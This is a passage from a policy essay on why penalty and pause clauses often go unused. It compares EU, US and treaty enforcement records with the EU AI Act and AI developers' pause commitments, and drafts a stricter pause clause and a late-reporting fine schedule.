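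Ireland matters so much because Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters there, and the regulator in a company's main EU location leads cross-border cases. One national office therefore had to investigate several of the world's richest companies, and regulators elsewhere accused it of being slow and lenient. The Irish regulator also needs a court to confirm a fine before it can collect, and an appeal can delay payment for years. It has received only a small fraction of the billions of euros it has imposed.

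For the AI Act, this suggests that the Commission may take years to impose its first large fine and longer to collect it. The comparison is weaker on who enforces the rules. Christoph points out that the Commission will fine AI providers directly, which avoids the delays of working through 27 national authorities. A company also cannot choose a lenient regulator by moving its headquarters. But no other EU authority can step in if the Commission is short of staff or worried about a trade dispute.

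The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is a closer guide, because the same institution enforces both laws' rules for these companies. The duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its case against X that December. It imposed no fines in the first year, and its €120 million fine on X came two years after the case opened. If it opened AI Act cases in December 2026 or January 2027 and they took as long, the first fine would arrive around the end of 2028. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the models under investigation would be long out of date by the time of a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can already answer a regulator by saying that they have shut a model down and are using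 a different one.

### Is four months a long time?

Four months without a fine is normal, and it would be premature to call the power dormant. Before fining a company, the Commission has to gather evidence, send its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. A fine that skipped these steps would probably fail in court. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also describes informal technical discussions with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough. By that standard, the Commission was quick to send formal requests within three weeks. New York City's agency, by contrast, spent two years waiting for complaints about hiring software.

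The share of breaches that lead to a fine cannot yet be calculated, because the Commission must find a breach before it can impose a fine, and it has not yet made such a finding. As with excessive deficits, it could avoid ever making one by leaving replies under assessment or accepting vague commitments. Christoph warns that providers would draw "the obvious conclusion" from such assurances. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has sufficient legal powers but lacks political backing and expertise.

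The unreported RubyGems incident may be a better early test than the break-ins. Proving that a required report never arrived takes little technical skill, and the Commission has already acknowledged the omission. Documents can prove this offence, as they could the false statistics for which the EU fined Spain and Austria. The Commission had no power to fine OpenAI in May, so it would have to show that the failure to report continued after August 2. If it could show that, a modest fine would be easier to defend in court than a large one based on a disputed reading of the research exemption, and it would give other developers a reason to report incidents on time.

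## What the cases share and which design features help

The table compares thirteen of the clauses described so far. The last column gives the share of breaches in which the enforcer applied the consequence, where the record allows a count.

| Clause | Trigger | Enforcer | Who bears the cost of acting | If nobody decides | Who can amend | Use given a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US coup clause | Army deposes an elected leader | State Department | State Department, in relations with the country | Aid continues | Congress | 11 of 18 |
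| Canadian disallowance | None stated | Federal cabinet | Cabinet, in votes | Provincial law stands | Federal and provincial governments together | No count possible; unused since 1943 |
| 25th Amendment, Section 4 | President "unable" to serve | Vice president and department heads | The same people, in their careers | President keeps power | Congress and the states | 0 of 1 clear case |
| EU deficit fines | Ministers find "no effective action" | Commission and ministers | Both, in political favours | No fine unless the Commission recommends one | EU legislators | 0 of 2 findings; 0 of 15 procedures |
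| Article 7 sanctions | "Serious and persistent breach" | All other EU leaders | Leaders, in later votes | No sanction | All member states | 0 of 2 proceedings |
| Challenge inspection | One member's suspicion | Any member state | The member that asks | Inspection goes ahead once a member asks | Member states | 0, despite proven breaches by Syria |
| Iran snapback | "Significant non-performance" | Any participant | The participants that act | Sanctions return 30 days after notice | Security Council | 1 of 1 breach, or 1 of 7 years |
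| US clawback rule | Corrected accounts show excess pay | Company's board | Directors | Company must recover the pay | SEC | 14 of 200 analyses; sums owed unknown |
| Anthropic's pause | Model outruns safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | Work continued | Anthropic | No breach found, by its own account |
| OpenAI's halt | Critical model without safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI | Work continues | OpenAI | 0 or 1 of 1 |
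| New York City hiring law | Tool without an audit or notice | City agency | Agency, in staff time | Employer carries on | City Council | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | Developer departs from its framework, misreports or misleads | Attorney general | Attorney general, in litigation | Developer carries on | Legislature; developers can rewrite their frameworks | No public finding |
| EU AI Act fines | Intentional or negligent breach | Commission | Commission, in staff and trade relations | Provider carries on | EU legislators | No finding after four months |

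### Testing the explanations

The harm enforcers risk to themselves by acting explains more of these cases than any other factor, but not all of them. New York City's agency risked little by fining employers but still rarely acted. Britain, France and Germany risked about as much over Iran in 2021 as in 2025, but acted only when their power to do so was about to expire. This explanation is also easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone who did nothing can point to some harm they avoided. The State Department cut off aid in eleven cases even though it had relations to protect in all of them, so what an enforcer risks must be weighed against what it gains.

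Poor detection explains much of the hiring law's record and perhaps some missing clawbacks, since companies do their own calculations. It does not explain the cases of the coup in Egypt, the French and German deficits or Iran's uranium, which were all public knowledge.

Vetoes stopped sanctions under Article 7, but ministers never voted on a warning either, even though no single ally could have vetoed one. Similarly, no country has requested a challenge inspection, though nobody holds a veto over those.

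Unclear wording gave Mike Pence a respectable reason to refuse to invoke the 25th Amendment in 2021, and it gave OpenAI a defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But clauses can also go unused when the facts are clear. Ronald Reagan was clearly unable to serve while under general anaesthetic in 1981, and the EU publishes its members' deficits as precise percentages.

Some powers go unused because people consider them improper. That is a plausible explanation for disallowance, though eighty years of disuse helped make it seem improper. It does not explain the case of the deficit rules, which European governments wrote for themselves and tightened in 2011.

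The remaining explanation is that the clause deterred breaches. Koremenos (2013) points out in *What's left out and why?* that a credible threat also leads some governments that would rather cheat to stay out of a treaty. Deterrence may be part of why the bar on insurrectionists in the US Constitution went largely unused for a century. But it cannot explain why a clause goes unused after a breach that everyone knows about, and the table contains several such cases.

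In most of the rows, enforcement has downsides for the enforcer, who is also free to do nothing. Either obstacle can be overcome. The EU suspended Hungary's funds partly because the governments voting were protecting their own taxpayers' money. The Europeans acted against Iran when waiting began to have downsides too. Four of the thirteen clauses have a default that favours action, but in three of them someone can prevent the default from applying. The Commission can recommend a fine of zero, no country has to request an inspection, and a company can decide that its accounts need no correction.

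### When states write punishment down

Koremenos also studied why some treaties contain written punishments, using a random sample of 234 treaties registered with the United Nations. Seventy-seven of them, or 33 percent, do. The share is 46 percent for economic treaties, 44 percent for human rights, 17 percent for security and 9 percent for the environment. The count uses a loose definition of punishment, since it includes treaties that only let members complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

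Governments tend to write penalties into treaties where they expect to need them. A strong temptation to cheat raises the chance of a written punishment by about 29 percentage points on average, and a time-inconsistency problem raises it by 43 points. An earlier version of the study, *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012), found that only six of the treaties offer members help with complying and only one offers a reward. This fits poorly with the managerial school's view that help is more useful than punishment.

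Koremenos's statistical model correctly predicts whether a treaty contains a penalty in 85 percent of cases. Thirteen treaties have no penalty even though the model gives at least even odds of one, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the convention on discrimination against women. Koremenos argues that members of such treaties often leave punishment informal on purpose, because they cannot agree on one rule for everyone or because powerful members want to decide case by case. The thirteen treaties do have more dissimilar members. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, the widest gap between two members averages 18.6 points, compared with 12.1 for treaties that have the expected penalty. Differences in military power are also larger. But the democracy comparison has data for only seven of the thirteen, and the military comparison covers only 28 treaties in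 total.

Informal punishment does happen. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is outside the sample, contains no penalties, yet the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. It imposed none on Syria, which Russia and China protected. When the United States considered strong measures against West Germany in 1975 over a nuclear deal with Brazil, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that this was the wrong way to treat a close ally. Koremenos rightly replies that formal penalties are applied unevenly too, but unwritten penalties give the enforcer even more room to spare its friends. An AI company keeps the same freedom for itself when it says it "may" pause.

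The sample shows what governments write but little about what they later do, and it does not explain why they accept penalties that could be used against them. *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties* (Hovi and Skodvin, 2017) suggests that the United States backs enforcement when it expects a large change in other countries' behaviour and little in its own. By that reasoning, a company has almost no motive to write a strong penalty into a policy that binds only itself, apart from the trust it may earn.

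### Measurable triggers and separate enforcers

A numerical trigger makes a breach harder to excuse. The Europeans could compare Iran's uranium enrichment with a limit of 3.67 percent, and the EU fined Spain and Austria for false statistics after investigators checked the accounts.

However, people start to manage a number once it triggers enforcement. Under a 1985 law, the US government had to cut spending whenever its forecast deficit exceeded a set threshold. In 1988 the forecast for the following fiscal year was $0.5 billion below the $146 billion threshold, so no cuts followed. The deficit then exceeded that year's target by about $17 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*. The next year it exceeded the target by more than $120 billion. A forecast is a poor trigger when the people who prepare it benefit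 from a low number. AI developers are in a similar position because they run their own capability tests.

Giving the decision to somebody else addresses that problem, though the new enforcer may depend on a different interested party. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, could fine Poland and Hungary without winning any government's vote. Congress tried something similar in 1985 by giving the final decision on spending cuts to the comptroller general, who heads its auditing office. The Supreme Court struck this down the next year by seven votes to two, ruling that an officer whom Congress could remove could not exercise executive power. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget director, whom the president can fire.

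Separating the enforcer from the company also has a drawback, because a company knows far more about its models than a regulator does, just as a New York employer knows how much weight it gives a hiring tool's score. A separate enforcer therefore needs the right to inspect and enough staff to use it. New York City's agency had subpoena power but still waited for complaints.

### Automatic cuts that Congress cancelled

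If enforcers prefer to do nothing, an obvious remedy is to make the penalty automatic. The United States has tried this with its budget for four decades.

The 1985 law set deficit targets that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. Missing the target was supposed to set off a sequester, a round of cuts across most programmes without a further vote. It did so three times:

- In fiscal year 1986 the cuts came to $11.7 billion and took full effect. The law had capped them at that amount, although the forecast was $48.6 billion over the target.
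- In fiscal year 1988 cuts worth $20 billion began in October 1987. Two months later Congress replaced them with a budget deal that its own budget office expected to save $34 billion.
- In fiscal year 1990 Congress reduced cuts of $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion.

In those three years the deficit exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average. The law still had some effect. The 1988 episode is the best evidence that an automatic penalty can work, because Congress and the president escaped it by agreeing on larger savings, though a stock market crash that October had also given them a reason to negotiate.

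The next attempt, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, did worse. Under the act, the budget office records how much each new tax or benefit law is expected to add to the deficit. It keeps one scorecard averaged over five years and another over ten. If either shows a net cost at the end of a session of Congress, the president has 14 days to order enough cuts to cancel it. No president has had to order these cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 measures between 2010 and 2025 whose costs were kept off the scorecards in whole or in part, and five laws that wiped the balances. Together they removed $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

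Congress most recently wiped the scorecards in a 2025 government funding law. Resetting them takes 60 votes in the Senate, and *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits* in the Washington Examiner quotes a budget analyst, Romina Boccia, who said the reset was put in that bill to get those votes. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) reported that neither scorecard showed a debit, so the president did not have to order cuts. The trigger has formally never been met, so by the table's measure the rate of use is zero out of zero, as it was for Anthropic's pause.

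The threat of enforcement may have kept some bills from reaching a vote. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* says the PAYGO law stopped many deficit-increasing bills from being considered, although it did not stop Congress from adding to the debt. The group campaigns for lower deficits and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the law's effect, but bills that nobody brought forward are hard to count.

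An automatic penalty is weaker when it is easier to cancel. Congress wrote the law that made it the target of automatic budget cuts, so it could also change that law. Iran's sanctions returned under a similar default, but Iran could not amend the Security Council's resolution, and its allies lacked the votes to keep the sanctions lifted.

### Protecting the rule from its authors

Strict legal barriers to amendment help less than they appear to. The Senate's 60-vote requirement gave the minority party a say, but the majority could attach the reset to a funding bill that both parties wanted to pass. The US Constitution is extremely hard to amend, which has preserved the text of Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, but nobody has ever used it.

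A rule may last longer if someone has a stake in keeping it. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, observes that trade agreements have survived well even though they often passed narrowly, after long fights between exporters and protected industries. Governments have been quicker to withdraw from or renegotiate investment treaties, which usually passed with little opposition. Nzelibe argues that a hard political fight leaves behind organised groups that will defend the result. This may not be the main cause, however, because trading partners can also retaliate against a government that raises tariffs, while a rich country has no equivalent response to a poor one that seizes foreign investments.

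Many people admired Anthropic's pause commitment, but no organised group had a vote on removing it. A waiting period would have given its supporters time to object. If a company could weaken its policy only after six months' notice, and never for a model already in training, it could still correct mistakes but could not easily rewrite a promise just before it applied. The drawback is that a badly drafted rule would also stay in force for six months.

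### Likely penalties and small ones

Criminologists have better data on whether likely penalties deter more than heavy ones. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research found consistent evidence that a greater chance of being caught discourages crime, but little evidence that making long prison sentences longer does. The finding concerns the risk of getting caught more than the risk of punishment afterwards, and offenders differ from governments and companies in many ways. Even so, the finding supports spending on inspection before raising a maximum fine.

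Hawaii tried small, quick penalties for people on probation. A judge began jailing them for a few days each time they failed a drug test. Previously, courts had let violations pile up before imposing a long sentence. In a randomised trial, people in the programme failed fewer tests and the police arrested them less often. A later trial in four other states found no overall fall in arrests, so the approach's success may depend on how well a court runs it.

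Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied villages that had shared pastures and irrigation water for generations, found that the lasting arrangements usually had graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated offences. However, the villagers could watch one another and had to go on living together.

People can also come to treat a small penalty as a price. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres introduced a modest fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Bulgaria's proposed fine carries the same risk, since it is about a hundredth of what its excess deficit is worth. The escalation matters more than the small first penalty, because without it the target can keep paying.

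### Letting private people sue

Private lawsuits remove the need for an official willing to enforce the law. Illinois and Texas, for example, both restrict how companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Of the three US states that had such laws by about 2021, only Illinois let individuals sue, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law.

Texas passed its law in 2009 and first sued under it in 2022, according to the law firm Hunton. That case, against Meta, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement, which the Texas Attorney General called the largest ever obtained by a single state. Although the state took thirteen years to sue, the settlement was large enough to get other companies' attention.

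A right to sue can also go unused for years, until somebody works out how to make money from it. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get written consent, with damages of up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Maatman and Riley (2026), in *The Landscape Of Privacy Class Actions Continued To Shift*, count about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016. The number rose after lawyers discovered the law. Legal Newsline reports 57 suits in 2017 and 321 in 2019, and Maatman and Riley count 427 in 2024.

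In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who scans a finger twice a day to clock in and out, 250 days a year, makes 2,500 scans over the five years that a claim can cover. Even a merely careless employer could therefore owe that worker up to $2.5 million. The judges acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, which limited each person to one recovery in August 2024. That cuts the same worker's maximum to $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the limit also covers cases that were already pending (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

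Filings fell 65 percent in 2025, to 150. Maatman and Riley, who defend companies against such suits, think plaintiffs' lawyers moved to laws that pay better. Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) reports that lawyers also see other causes. Even so, 150 suits in a year is far more than Texas brought in thirteen years, and the Illinois legislature left the right to sue in place. The cut in damages probably made the law easier to defend politically.

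Private lawsuits work better when the people harmed can tell that a breach has occurred. A worker in Illinois knows that the time clock scans fingerprints, but a rejected job applicant in New York usually doesn't know that software scored the application. When an AI company skips a safeguard, there may be no victim until something goes badly wrong. Employees are the most likely to know about that kind of breach, so a private right to enforce a safety policy would do the most good if they held it.

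### Deadlines and money held in advance

Unlike Article 7, some of the clauses have deadlines, but a deadline can force a decision without forcing a penalty. In 2016 the European Commission had 20 days to recommend fines for Spain and Portugal, and it met the deadline by recommending none. Congress likewise knows from the 14-day limit in the US budget law when it has to wipe the scorecards. A deadline works better when missing it has a consequence, as with the snapback.

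When the enforcer still holds the money, the party being penalized has to fight to get it, rather than the enforcer having to fight to get it back. This helped Wells Fargo's directors, who mostly cancelled shares and options that the bank had not yet handed over, and the EU, when it suspended Hungary's funds.

The deposit has to be real and large enough. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but some states let large companies offer their own financial strength as the guarantee. Several of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's promise to pay from future revenue would have the same weakness, because that revenue might depend on the model the developer was supposed to stop building.

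### Building a pause clause

Suppose an AI company starts with a one-sentence policy: "We will pause development of any model that becomes dangerous before we have adequate safeguards." This leaves the company to decide what "dangerous" means, when to check for danger, how long to pause and whether to keep the promise. The table adds to the policy one sentence at a time, using illustrative numbers.

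| Sentence added | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "A model is dangerous if it completes two of the ten attacks listed in the annex." | Arguments about the trigger | The company avoids running the tests |
| "We will test every three months, and a missed test counts as a dangerous result." | Avoiding measurement | The company marks its own work |
| "An outside evaluator with a fixed three-year term will run the tests and publish the results within seven days." | Self-judgment and delay | The company disputes the result and carries on |
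| "Training of that model then stops for 30 days, and for 30 more each time its safeguards fail a retest." | Inaction, and a penalty too heavy for anyone to apply | A false alarm stops a safe model |
| "If we keep training, a trustee will give our $2 billion deposit to public safety research." | Ignoring the stop | Carrying on may be worth more than $2 billion |
| "A change that weakens this clause takes effect after 180 days and never applies to a model already in training." | Last-minute rewriting | The company weakens the clause between models |
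| "Any employee may ask a court to enforce this clause." | An evaluator or trustee who does nothing | Courts are slow and may decline to hear the case |

The finished clause is much harder to evade than the original, but it does not bind the company's rivals. Suppose a 60-day stop would cost the company $1 billion if its competitors faced the same rule, and $5 billion if they did not, because customers would leave. With $2 billion on deposit, the company would stop in the first case but give up the deposit and keep training in the second. A $6 billion deposit would make it stop in both cases, but few companies would agree to one, and a rival could still build the dangerous model.

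An escape clause would spare the company this choice by letting it skip the pause when a rival is careless. If the policy has such a clause, the evaluator should decide whether the rival qualifies, since Anthropic and OpenAI each kept that judgment for themselves. The policy could instead include a clause that takes effect only when named competitors have signed the same text. The company then wouldn't put itself at a disadvantage by going first, but any of those competitors could block the clause by not signing. A law can bind all developers in a country's jurisdiction, but not those outside it.

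A fine needs fewer additions, because the law already covers competitors in the same market. Take the sentence "The regulator may fine a developer up to 3 percent of turnover for breaking this Act." It tells nobody what a particular breach will cost, and it allows the regulator to wait forever. For a breach that is easy to prove, such as a missing incident report, the legislature could write this instead:

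1. "A developer that reports an incident late owes $100,000 for each day of delay, rising to $1 million a day after the first month." The penalty starts small, and the developer cannot treat it as a fixed price.
2. "The developer owes half if it reports the incident before the regulator asks." This makes admission cheaper than silence.
3. "The regulator must collect the fine within 90 days or publish its reasons for waiving it." The regulator can still show mercy, but it can no longer do so by forgetting.

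A developer that volunteered a report ten days late would owe $500,000, while one that stayed silent for 90 days, until the regulator found out, would owe $63 million. This wording does not help if nobody discovers the incident, and legislators can still postpone the whole law. It would also work badly for vaguer duties, such as assessing risks adequately, because officials would have to argue about when the breach began.

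### When a mandatory trigger goes wrong

Both drafts assume that the trigger usually identifies real danger. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The test will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so 84 percent of the pauses will be mistakes. After a few mistaken pauses, the company's staff and customers will reasonably want the clause removed.

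Automatic rules sometimes misfire. The Congressional Research Service reports that two small rounds of automatic US budget cuts in fiscal year 1991 were accidents. The larger one took $395 million from international programmes, and Congress reversed it five months later. The Illinois rule also produced a result few people would have chosen, damages for each fingerprint scan.

People can also respond to a rigid trigger by preventing anyone from measuring what it depends on. Congress did this openly when it ordered the budget office to leave the cost of new laws off the scorecards. New York employers had reason to keep poor audit results to themselves, and Holden Karnofsky described the pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models were not dangerous. Counting a missed test as a dangerous result stops a company from avoiding the trigger by skipping the test, but the company could still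 choose easier tests or stop looking for abilities that the annex does not mention. The information lost may be more valuable than the pause.

A second, more careful test would catch many false alarms. If it ran during the first 30-day stop, a safe model would be delayed by a month at most. Some power to override the trigger is probably necessary too, because an annex can't cover every case. Under the budget laws, the people who wanted relief could grant it to themselves, and overrides became routine. An override is safer if an outsider has to approve it, give public reasons and renew it every month, so that continuing the exception takes more effort than letting it end.
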